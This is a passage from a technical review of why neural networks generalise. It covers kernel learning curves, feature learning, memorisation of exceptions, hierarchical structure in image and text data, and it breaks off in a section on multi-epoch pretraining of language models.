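which is about 0.109. Each strong mode then has learnability 0.90 and each weak mode 0.009. The sum of Lᵢ² is about 9, so E₀ is about 1.10. If the target lies entirely in the strong modes, the error is 1.10 × 0.098², or about 1 per cent of the target's variance. If it lies entirely in the weak modes, the error is 1.10 × 0.991², or about 108 per cent. The table also shows what happens with ten times the data, and with a hundred times as many weak modes whose eigenvalues are a hundredth as large.

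| Where the target lies | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 100 examples, a million weak modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong modes | 1.06% | 0.009% | 1.07% |
| Weak modes | 107.9% | 91.0% | 108.8% |

For both targets, the errors hardly change in the last column, where the model has about a hundred times as many features. The errors in the two rows differ by a factor of about a hundred because the kernel matches one target better than the other. The kernel, the number of examples and the perfect fit to the training data are the same in both rows. The match also determines how fast the error falls with more data. Ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of more than 100 in the top row, but only by about a sixth in the bottom row.

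An error above 100 per cent means the model does worse than it would by always predicting zero. The model has fitted a weak-mode target with a mixture of other modes, mostly strong ones, and it predicts that mixture on new inputs. Simon and colleagues show that the error rises from the first training example for modes with small enough eigenvalues, which in this kernel means below about 0.25.

Real targets presumably mix the two cases. If a target had 90 per cent of its power in the strong modes and 10 per cent in the weak ones, the error after 100 examples would be 11.7 per cent, nearly all of it from the weak part.

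### Predictions for real images

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on handwritten digits from MNIST, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. They compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the top modes held more of the labels' power for 0s and 1s. The error on that task fell faster, closely following the predicted curve. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also similar, but the power in the top modes differed greatly. The formula predicted both learning curves well.

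They call this match between the target and the top modes "task-model alignment." They also prove that, within their theory, one target has lower relative error than another at every sample size if its share of power in the top modes is at least as large, however many modes are counted.

The formulas carry over to trained networks of moderate width. Simon and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The learnabilities and test errors agreed well with the predictions, and in one experiment the agreement persisted at widths as small as 20. However, Canatar and colleagues found that a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, trained on artificial data, matched the theory only up to a certain number of examples. They attributed the departure to the network's finite width.

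Evidence on larger convolutional networks is less direct. Simon and colleagues cite 2022 work by Wei and co-workers, in which similar formulas accurately predicted the results of kernel regression on CIFAR-100 using tangent kernels taken from ResNets. This tests the theory on a realistic kernel, but not whether a ResNet trained in the usual way behaves like a kernel method.

These formulas predict test error itself, which the bounds on trained networks never came close to doing. But they require the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which researchers estimate from a large sample of labelled images, so Simon and colleagues call the result an "omniscient" estimate. For fixed kernels, it makes the level question a precise question about the data, but it doesn't explain why the labels of photographs lie mostly in modes that a network learns quickly.

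The same theory helps explain why a network that reuses its training images does almost as well as an identical network that gets new ones at every step, a question Nakkiran and colleagues left open. Simon and colleagues use the fact that stopping training early has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty puts a lower limit on κ, and this limit falls as training time increases. Early in training, κ is at this limit whatever the number of examples, so extra data make no difference. Once κ reaches the value set by n, further training has no effect. In kernel regression on MNIST, the error curves for different sample sizes overlapped at first and then separated near the predicted times. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

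### Targets that a fixed kernel finds hard

The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all input directions alike. If the data are also spread evenly in all directions, every mode of a given polynomial degree has the same eigenvalue. In D dimensions there are on the order of D^l modes of degree l. The kernel can't learn any of them ahead of the others, so it needs about D^l examples to learn patterns of that degree, as Canatar and colleagues show. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over their 3,072 dimensions, quadratic patterns would take on the order of 9 million examples and cubic ones 29 billion. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the problem easier.

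The conservation law gives a lower bound with hardly any calculation. Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the target is the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃. There are 161,700 ways to choose three numbers out of 100. For a kernel of this type, all these products are modes with the same eigenvalue, so they have equal learnability, and the total can't exceed n. The learnability of the target is therefore at most n/161,700, and its squared error is at least

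(1 − n/161,700)².

Getting the error below 0.25 takes at least 80,850 examples. But 25 random examples almost always rule out every choice of three numbers except the right one, because a wrong choice agrees with each example only half the time.

Simon and colleagues apply this argument to parity, the product of all d numbers, and find that the number of examples the kernel needs grows as 2^(d−1). For d = 21, the kernel needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, to get its error below 0.25.

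A network that learns features can avoid some of this difficulty, because it can learn which directions matter. The simplest case is a single-index target, y = g(w·x), which depends on only one direction w in d-dimensional space. If the network's hidden weights turn towards w, the network then only has to learn g, a function of one variable.

How hard it is to find w depends on g. A randomly chosen weight vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with w. If g has a linear trend, every example moves the weights slightly towards w. If it has none, the shift is proportional to some power of the overlap, so it is tiny for large d. The information exponent s makes this exact. It is the lowest nonzero degree that appears when g is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2021 that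 gradient descent using each example once needs about d examples to find w when s is 1, slightly more when s is 2, and about d^(s−1) when s is larger.

Two cubic targets show the difference. The first, z³, equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a linear part and its exponent is 1. The second, z³ − 3z, has an exponent of 3. With d = 1,000, a feature-learning network needs on the order of a thousand examples to find the direction for z³ and a million for z³ − 3z. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of d³, or a billion, to learn either target fully, though it learns the linear part of z³, which is 60 per cent of the variance, from about d examples.

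The exponent reflects the training method as well as the target. Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu showed in 2024 that gradient descent can learn any polynomial g from close to d examples if it reuses examples.

Multi-index targets depend on a few directions instead of one, so the order in which the network finds them matters. In the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the linear term makes some hidden units respond to x₁. The term x₁x₂ then steadily pushes those units to respond to x₂ as well, and once they respond to both, the last term does the same for x₃. If the target is only the product x₁x₂x₃, there are no simpler terms to learn first, and the network has to find all three inputs at once.

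Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz define the leap of the target as the largest number of new inputs that a network must find in a single step. They conjectured in 2023, and proved for some cases, how the amount of training needed grows with the leap. The table gives the number of examples that gradient descent would need under their conjecture if it used each example once, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

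| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Feature-learning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d³ | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d³ | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d³ | d² |

All three targets contain a cubic term, so the kernel needs about the same number of samples to learn each one. For the network, adding easy terms to a hard target reduces the number of samples needed to learn the hard term. This does not happen in the kernel formulas, where each mode's learnability is independent of the rest of the target.

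### Lazy and rich training on images

These results assume unstructured inputs, which favours a network that discovers the structure in the target. We need experiments to find out whether feature learning helps on photographs, and we can run them without changing the architecture. If we divide the sum in the toy network above by h instead of √h, each weight has to move by an amount comparable to its own size before the output changes by 1. The kernel then changes substantially, and the network learns features even when it is very wide.

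Geiger and colleagues describe a setting that moves a network gradually between the two regimes. Subtract the network's starting output, multiply what remains by a number α, and train the result:

f(x) = α × [output now − output at the start].

If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and training is lazy. If α is around 1/√h or smaller, the weights must change a lot, and training is rich. Both versions have the same parameters and, if the network is large enough, both fit the training set. A difference in their test errors therefore measures what feature learning contributes.

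In experiments published in 2019 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar data sets, Geiger, Spigler, Jacot and Wyart found that fully connected networks generally had lower test error with lazy training, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features. Petrini and co-workers proposed an explanation in 2022. Feature learning tends to produce sparse features, which respond to only a few directions in the input. Such features suit a single-index target, but they make the learned function less smooth, and a good image classifier's output should change little when a picture shifts or deforms slightly.

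So whether feature learning helps depends on the task and the architecture. The finding for convolutional networks may partly explain why larger starting weights hurt the ResNets of Das and colleagues, because large starting weights tend to make training lazier. However, that experiment did not measure how much the features changed.

Zhang and colleagues showed, in kernel experiments with fixed random filters, that convolution helps even without feature learning. A fixed kernel can suit photographs quite well if its designer builds in the right assumptions.

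### A nonlinear network that finds a direction

Exact results for networks that learn features usually come from drastic simplifications. One approach replaces gradient descent with a Bayesian average over all settings of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to how well it fits the data. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Nisch, 2026) explains an example by Rubin and collaborators, a two-layer network in which both layers can adapt to a target that depends on one direction.

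The derivation considers how one hidden unit responds to the error that all the others leave. The response depends only on the unit's overlap with the target direction. At first the most probable overlaps lie around zero. At a critical point, new peaks of probability appear at a definite distance from zero, so a group of units lines up with the target direction while the other directions stay as they were. Test error drops abruptly at this transition. Rubin and collaborators connect it to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it begins to predict well on new data.

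The network can also use an easy linear part of the target to learn a harder cubic part, much as in the staircase. But Nisch says there is no general theory of which features a nonlinear network learns.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In the theory of benign overfitting, fitting noise is at best harmless. But some tasks require a network to fit labels that follow no pattern. A language model has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) calculates how well a model can do both.

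The inputs are Gaussian points in d dimensions. A fraction 1 − r of the training labels follow a rule that assigns +1 to points on one side of a plane and −1 to points on the other. The remaining fraction r are random labels, called "facts". Nothing in the training data marks which labels are which. The learner's error on the rule is the fraction of new points it puts on the wrong side, and its error on the facts is the fraction of random training labels it fails to reproduce.

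A linear classifier can't do well on both. A kernel can, and only two properties of the kernel matter. Write K as a function of the cosine between two inputs. In many dimensions two different inputs are almost at right angles, so only the slope of K near zero, A = K′(0), affects how one input influences another. An input has a cosine of 1 with itself, where K contains an additional amount

B = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

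The slope A lets the model learn the rule. B affects predictions only on training inputs, so the model can use B to store a fact without changing its predictions on other inputs.

B also affects learning of the rule, because it enters the equations in the same place as an explicit penalty on large weights. For predictions on new inputs, it makes no difference whether the regularisation comes from B or from the penalty. For the facts it matters a great deal, since B helps the model recall them and a penalty makes it forget them. With squared error, Farné and colleagues find that the best exact fit has

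B/A = π / (2(1 − r)²) − 1,

whatever the number of examples. At this ratio the kernel recalls every fact, and no penalty would improve its predictions on the rule. When a tenth of the labels are facts, the best ratio is 0.94. When half are facts, it is 5.3. The kernel of a wide random network with ReLU units has a ratio of only 0.36. With a tenth facts, it must either forget some of them or accept a higher error on the rule.

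In this model, memorising facts adds little error on new points when data are scarce. If a tenth of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel recalls every fact and is wrong on 20.8 per cent of new points. The lowest error any method could reach is 20.1 per cent. In agreement with other work on model size, the best achievable combinations of rule error and recall improve as the number of random features grows, and they quickly approach the infinite-width limit.

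With more data, the kernel's error on the rule shrinks as (n/d)^(−1/2), more slowly than the lowest possible error, which shrinks as (n/d)^(−1). At 100 examples per dimension, again with facts making up a tenth of the examples, the leading terms of the formulas give an error of about 3.1 per cent for the kernel and 0.7 per cent for the best possible method. At 10,000 examples per dimension, the kernel's error is nearly fifty times the minimum. With squared error, neither the choice of kernel nor the amount of regularisation changes the exponent, and numerical results suggest that the same is true of the hinge loss. A better-matched kernel lowers the error by a useful amount at moderate sample sizes, but making the error shrink at a faster rate requires a different kind of learner.

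Farné and colleagues then tried a version of the task with photographs, in which the rule was to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs and pictures of cars had random labels. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off, but A and B no longer determined the error curve. Two kernels with the same A and B had different curves, so the structure of the images matters in ways that the Gaussian model leaves out.

One experiment measured the effect of learned features using convolutional networks trained on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were cars. Everything except the output layer was then frozen, and that layer was refitted with penalties of every strength. With random features, the output layer that predicted cats and dogs best failed to reproduce the labels of many of the cars. Features learned by a two-layer network improved both results, but some trade-off between them remained. With features from a four-layer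 network, the output layer with the lowest test error still reproduced the label of every car.

The number of features can't explain this, because the two-layer network passed 14,204 features to its output layer and the four-layer network only 432. Before training, those 432 features couldn't fit the random labels even without a penalty. Training must have arranged them so that the output layer could easily read off both the rule and the facts. The networks had about the same number of trainable parameters, but they differed in more than depth, so the experiment doesn't establish that depth made the difference. It also doesn't explain how training arranged the features.

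Other solvable models from 2026 address the same balance. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses kernel regression on a task where a learner must infer an ordering from comparisons and remember one comparison that violates it. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can recall the facts while its error on the rule falls as fast as possible. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* describes mathematically when transformers can do this. The account relies on an internal representation with one block that carries the rule and an independent block where the network can store the exceptions.

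## Structure in data that makes high-dimensional tasks learnable

The kernel formulas don't explain why the labels of photographs lie mostly in modes that a network learns quickly. Without some special structure in the data, the curse of dimensionality would make learning from images and text require more examples than any realistic training set contains. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure. Photographs may occupy few dimensions, their labels may stay the same under small deformations, they may consist of parts made of smaller parts, or the rule that labels them may break down into small steps. These ideas overlap, but they imply different things about which networks should succeed and how much data they should need.

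### Few dimensions

A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within that part. A thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however it winds through a room. One can estimate the dimension of a dataset by counting the data points within a small distance of a given point. If the data evenly fill a d-dimensional surface, doubling that distance multiplies the count by 2^d.

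*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 dimensions for ImageNet. Like the estimate of about 30 for CIFAR-10, this is still much too high to explain learning. A generic task in 50 dimensions would need on the order of e^50 examples, or more than 10^21, but ImageNet has about 10^7.

A smoother target takes less data to learn. If the target has s bounded derivatives, the learning-curve exponent is roughly s/d rather than 1/d. With d = 50, s would have to be 15 to 25 to match the exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 that Geiger and colleagues cite for ImageNet. Cagnetta and colleagues consider so many bounded derivatives unrealistic. They add that ordinary kernels already benefit from low dimension and smoothness, so these properties can't explain why deep networks outperform kernels on many benchmarks.

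Intrinsic dimension also can't explain why one architecture does better than another on the same photographs. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the distances between images unchanged, so the dimension stays the same. Yet when Lotfi and colleagues did this, their convolutional network lost its advantage.

*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if a label depends on only a few hidden coordinates, the network still has to learn to map pixels to those coordinates. This is easy for textbook examples such as a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, but no one yet knows whether any method can do it efficiently for complex real data.

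### Small deformations

A slightly stretched picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat proposed that deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality by becoming insensitive to such small, smooth deformations (diffeomorphisms). They had designed convolutional networks by hand to have this property, and the networks performed well.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured whether ordinary training has the same effect. They generated random smooth deformations that typically moved the image by about one pixel. For comparison, they added random noise η that changed the pixel values by the same total amount as a deformation τ. Their measure is

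R_f = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the network's output for image x. If R_f is 1, the network is as sensitive to deformations as to noise.

Before training, R_f was close to 1. Training generally lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in ResNet and EfficientNet, two modern convolutional designs, but raised it in a fully connected network. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, R_f fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other data sets. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was close to 0.2√R_f, which is 20 per cent when R_f is 1 and 2 per cent when R_f is 0.01. The logarithms of test error and R_f had a correlation of 0.97.

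Insensitivity to deformations correlated much more weakly with test error when it was not measured relative to noise. As the training set grew, networks always became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformations sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Petrini and colleagues explain the increase in noise sensitivity with an example. Suppose the class of a point depends only on its horizontal position, and two training points from different classes lie just on either side of the boundary but far apart vertically. A network that uses both coordinates can fit them with an output that changes gradually, but one that ignores the vertical coordinate must change its output steeply across the boundary, along its whole length. This makes it more sensitive to noise, even though it predicts better.

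The correlation does not establish that stability causes low test error. The 15 architectures differ in many ways, and Petrini and colleagues did not vary stability while holding everything else fixed. Pretraining EfficientNet on ImageNet improved both its stability and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, as would happen if better features caused both. They cite a 2020 experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert in which enforcing stability to shifts of the image improved performance. This is more direct evidence, but it does not cover deformations in general.

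The rise of R_f in the fully connected network is consistent with such networks often doing better on images with lazy training. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) shows that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input, but can do badly at learning to ignore rotations or smooth deformations.

### Parts within parts

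Locality is one property that favours convolutional networks. If the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one small patch of the image, the number of examples needed depends on the patch size, not the image size. This holds even for kernels that learn no features. But a sum over patches can't express how distant parts combine, such as whether two eyes and a mouth form a face. A hierarchy can represent these relationships by combining small patches into larger parts and then combining those parts.

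The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues is an artificial task of this kind and works like a grammar. A class label generates a short group of high-level symbols, each of these generates a group of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. Every symbol has several equivalent expansions, called synonyms. The expansions are chosen at random before training begins and then stay fixed, and no two symbols share an expansion.

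One example task has 8 classes, 3 levels and 8 symbols at each level, and each class or symbol has 8 synonyms, which are pairs of symbols from the level below. Generating an input starts by replacing the class label with one of its 8 pairs. Replacing each of those 2 symbols with one of its own pairs gives 4 symbols, and doing the same again gives the 8 symbols of the input. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among 8 options, so each class has 8^7 inputs, or about 2.1 million. The 8 classes together have 8^8 inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is every possible sequence of 8 symbols, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. The task isn't smooth either, because changing a single symbol can change the class.

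Deep networks nevertheless learned such tasks from about

P* ≈ n_c m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. P* is the training-set size at which test error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing, which in this case means below 8.75 per cent. A fourth level would raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but P* only to 32,768.

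### How counting reveals the synonyms

The training data contain only inputs and class labels, so the network has to learn which pairs of symbols are synonyms. Counting how often each pair occurs in each class, for example as the first two symbols of the input, makes this possible. Pairs that stand for the same symbol have equal true frequencies within each class, because the higher-level rules do not distinguish between them. The frequencies usually differ when pairs stand for different symbols, because the random rules make some symbols more common in some classes than in others.

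The training set has to be large enough for these differences to stand out from sampling error. In the worked case, there are 8³ = 512 ways to choose rules from a label down to the first pair and 64 possible pairs, so each pair can be reached in about 8 ways. Random counts with a mean of 8 vary by about √8, so the true frequencies differ between pairs by about 35 per cent. With P training examples, each combination of a pair and a class occurs about P/512 times, which gives a relative sampling error of about √(512/P). This error is 100 per cent with 512 examples, which hides the differences, and falls to 35 per cent with 4,096, which is as large as the differences. For other sizes, the same calculation gives n_c m^L as the number of examples needed.

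Once a network treats synonyms alike, it in effect replaces each pair of symbols with a single symbol. The input shrinks from 8 symbols to 4, then to 2, and finally to the class. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this in trained convolutional networks, including one trained on the worked case, by swapping synonyms and measuring how much each layer's response changed. Layers from the second on were insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, and layers from the third on were also insensitive to swaps one level higher. These insensitivities all appeared at about the training-set size at which test error fell.

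Hierarchical data was unlearnable without correlations between groups of symbols and classes. Cagnetta and colleagues constructed rules that make every group of symbols equally common in every class, so counting the groups gives no information about the class. Convolutional networks of suitable depth then performed close to chance, particularly with more than two symbols per level, even when the training set contained over 90 per cent of all possible inputs.

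Shallow networks did much worse than deep ones on the ordinary version of the task. Two-layer networks needed to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length. They lack the later layers in which a deep network combines the symbols it has already identified. Depth alone wasn't enough, since deep networks in the kernel regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the task.

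The experiments tested two-layer networks only on tasks with two levels, so the networks' predicted failure on deeper hierarchies is an extrapolation. The result for deep networks has firmer support. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can learn these tasks from about m^L examples, ignoring smaller factors. The proof uses a convolutional network with one layer per level and filters that match the groups exactly. The layers are trained one at a time, starting from the input, and each learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone. The layer can't recover the hidden symbol, but it learns how likely each class is given the group, and the next layer uses these probabilities in place of the symbol.

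The theorem holds only if groups with different meanings have sufficiently different class frequencies. Ren and colleagues verify this condition for random rules in one range of sizes. The proof does not cover ordinary training, which adjusts all layers at once, and it does not show that shallow networks must fail.

### From the model to photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues use their formula to estimate how many examples CIFAR-10 should require. With 10 classes, 3 levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, P* is between 1,250 and 33,750, which is comparable with what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable and didn't measure them. With 2 levels the lower end of the range would be 250, and with 4 levels the upper end would be about 506,000, so the agreement is weak evidence.

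The model's learning curve also differs in shape from those of real tasks, which are often close to power laws. In the model, test error stays high and then drops steeply near P*. One likely reason for the difference is that the model uses all expansions equally often. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that no input in the basic model is rarer than any other. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that uneven frequencies could produce several thresholds instead of one.

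Architecture also matters less in the basic model than on real images. Deep fully connected networks learn the model from about as few examples as convolutional ones, but they do much worse on CIFAR-10. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) made architecture matter by adding blank space to the model. In their sparse version, each meaningful symbol shares a small cell with s₀ blanks and can sit anywhere in the cell. A blank generates only blanks at the level below. In their worked example, which has one blank per cell, only 8 of the 64 input positions hold meaningful symbols. These symbols can shift slightly without changing the class, much as an eye can sit a little further left in a drawing of a dog.

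Tomasini and Wyart compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones, which look at the same small patches but have separate weights at every position. With s₀ blanks per cell and L levels, the blanks multiplied the number of examples needed by (s₀ + 1)² for convolutional networks and by (s₀ + 1)^L for locally connected ones. With one blank per cell, these factors are 4 and 8 for three levels, and would be 4 and 64 for six. Sharing weights across positions therefore saves more data as the hierarchy gets deeper.

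The sparse model could also explain why stability correlates with test error. At the same training-set size, networks became insensitive to both synonyms and small movements of the symbols, and their test error fell. Tomasini and Wyart conclude that learning the hierarchy produces both stability and low error. If this is also true of photographs, a network made stable to deformations without learning how the parts combine could still have high test error.

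### Signs of hierarchy in real images and text

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used one to look for hierarchy in ImageNet. They added noise to a photograph and had the model remove it, which produced a new picture. For the random hierarchy model, they calculated that as the amount of noise increases, the class should survive up to a threshold and then change abruptly. Low-level features should change gradually, and some should remain after the class has changed.

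The experiment on photographs gave the same pattern. Sclocchi and colleagues compared 10,000 original pictures with the diffusion model's new versions of them by passing both through a trained image classifier. Similarity in the classifier's final output dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process, while similarity in the early layers declined smoothly. Around the drop, similarity became highest in the early layers. In one example, the diffusion model turned a dog into a jaguar with the dog's ears and paws.

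*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) then examined which parts of an input change together. In the hierarchy model, changing a symbol near the top replaces a whole block of the input. The blocks should be largest at the noise level where the class changes, and smaller at lower or higher levels.

To test this on text, they masked some of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and had a diffusion language model fill them in. The changes were correlated over the longest distance, 7 or 8 tokens, when they masked about 60 per cent of the passage. They also divided each ImageNet picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and found that the blocks were largest at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising time.

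Ruderman and Bialek found that photographs have long-range correlations in brightness. As a control for this, Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the calculation for an artificial random field with correlations of that general kind but no hierarchy. The distance over which changes were correlated grew steadily with the noise and was greatest at the end of the process, so spatial correlations alone do not produce a peak in the middle.

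These results are good evidence that images and text have some hierarchical structure. However, they rely on trained networks to generate the new samples and, for photographs, to compare them. The agreement for photographs is also only qualitative. Finally, the results don't include the number of levels or synonyms, which are needed to calculate a test error.

### Functions built from small steps

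Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues defend a more general idea, compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if one can compute it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with d, each using at most a small, fixed number of variables. For example, one can add 1,000 numbers two at a time in 999 steps. Classifying an input from the example hierarchy takes 7 steps, each turning a pair of symbols into one symbol or into the class.

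Every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, which means it can be broken into steps that each take only a few inputs. The proof translates the calculation into a circuit with polynomially many gates, each of which is one such step. According to a 2017 theorem by Poggio and co-workers, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to accuracy ε, while a deep network whose connections follow the function's steps needs about d ε^(−2). With 8 variables and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters compared with 800, ignoring constants.

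These theorems show that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent can find them from examples. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1986 that no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity is not enough for efficient learning. The hierarchy without correlations is a small example. Classifying an input takes the same 7 steps, but training a matching network on it fails.

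Compositional sparsity also can't explain why tasks involving photographs are easier to learn than other computable tasks, because all computable tasks have it. An explanation would have to identify which compositionally sparse functions gradient descent can learn, which Danhofer and colleagues list as an open problem. Staircase functions are one learnable family. In general, it is unclear whether stochastic gradient descent can learn the intermediate steps without help, or which steps it would learn when a function has several possible decompositions.

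Learning is much easier when there is training data for every intermediate step, because a learner can master the steps separately and then combine them. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that step-by-step reasoning helps language models for this reason, and suggest that ordinary text supplies many of the intermediate results. This doesn't help explain image classifiers, which train on only pixels and a final label.

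### Predictions that could fail

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way and replacing the labels at random affect the proposed structures differently.

| Structure | Pixels shuffled | Labels random |
|---|---|---|
| Few intrinsic dimensions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Labels that survive smooth deformations | Lost | Lost |
| Parts within parts | Kept, but the parts are scattered | Lost |
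| Compositional sparsity | Kept | Lost |

Random labels raise test error to chance without changing the images' intrinsic dimension, so low intrinsic dimension can't be sufficient for learning. Deformation stability and a hierarchy of local parts both depend on which pixels are neighbours, so either can explain why shuffling pixels harms convolutional networks.

Some of the proposals support one another. Petrini treats small deformations and synonym swaps as changes that a network can learn to ignore, which leaves it fewer dimensions to handle. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, the effective dimension of the hidden layers fell as the network merged synonyms. Learning can therefore produce low-dimensional representations inside a network, even when the original data fill their space.

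Researchers disagree about why convolution helps. Danhofer and colleagues attribute its success to small filters, not to using the same filter at every position. In Tomasini and Wyart's sparse hierarchy, however, sharing filters across positions greatly reduces the amount of training data needed. Training convolutional and locally connected networks on photographs, with training sets of several sizes, would show how much of the benefit comes from small filters and how much from sharing them.

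The simplest low-dimensional account assumes only that the target varies smoothly. Measured learning curves fall much faster than this assumption can explain, so the account fails. Every efficiently computable task is compositionally sparse, so no learning curve could be evidence against the compositional sparsity account without an added claim about what training can find. The causal version of the deformation hypothesis implies that reducing R_f while keeping the architecture and data fixed should lower test error.

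The random hierarchy model more specifically predicts that a network will begin to treat synonyms alike when the training set is just large enough for their correlations with the label to stand out from sampling noise. The network's test error should fall at the same training set size. Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing this on language models by exchanging synonyms in real text.

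## Learning curves of large models

Developers train large language models on so much text that a model may see each passage only once. A model that never sees the same example twice has no fixed sample to overfit, so there is much less need to explain why its size doesn't cause overfitting. Researchers still need to explain why its test loss is as low as it is, and they can make this question more precise by plotting test loss against the amount of training text and asking why the curve has its particular height and slope.

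Loss is again the average negative log probability of the true next token, in nats. Guessing uniformly among 8,192 tokens gives a loss of 9.0, while a loss of 3 is as good as guessing uniformly among about 20 tokens, a number called the perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training to reduce this loss as building a compressor of text or, equivalently, a predictor. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Explaining low loss therefore explains only part of what finished models can do.

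### One pass through the text

When a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, its training and test loss are nearly equal, because each batch of text is new to the model. This is how language models are ordinarily trained. In the Deep Bootstrap experiments, a network was given an endless supply of new images only as an artificial comparison.

These models usually aren't overparameterised either, if each token counts as an example. Hoffmann and co-workers (2022) recommend about 20 tokens per parameter in their "Chinchilla" study, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want small, cheap models have used up to 2,000. A proof that extra parameters do no harm therefore explains little here, and we still need to explain why the models reach a loss of 3 when guessing gives 9.

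### Repeated text brings overfitting back

Single-pass training may not last. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent. Developers who run short of text can train on it more than once, which again raises the question of how model size affects overfitting.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers for multiple epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, test loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum test loss in fewer epochs.

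Kim and colleagues studied the same problem with 200 million tokens and networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters per token. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs raised the test loss. Using too many parameters also raised it. The network with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size. Image classifiers mostly did not show this textbook rise in test loss with the number of parameters N.

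Stronger regularisation removed it. The best weight decay for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual value, and with weight decay tuned at each size, the loss fell steadily with N. Its fitted curve was

3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. For the image networks of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay changed accuracy by about a point and was not needed to prevent overfitting. For language models on repeated text, the answer to the size question depends on it.

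Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several independently trained networks. They extrapolated each recipe to unlimited computing power, keeping the 200 million tokens fixed.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
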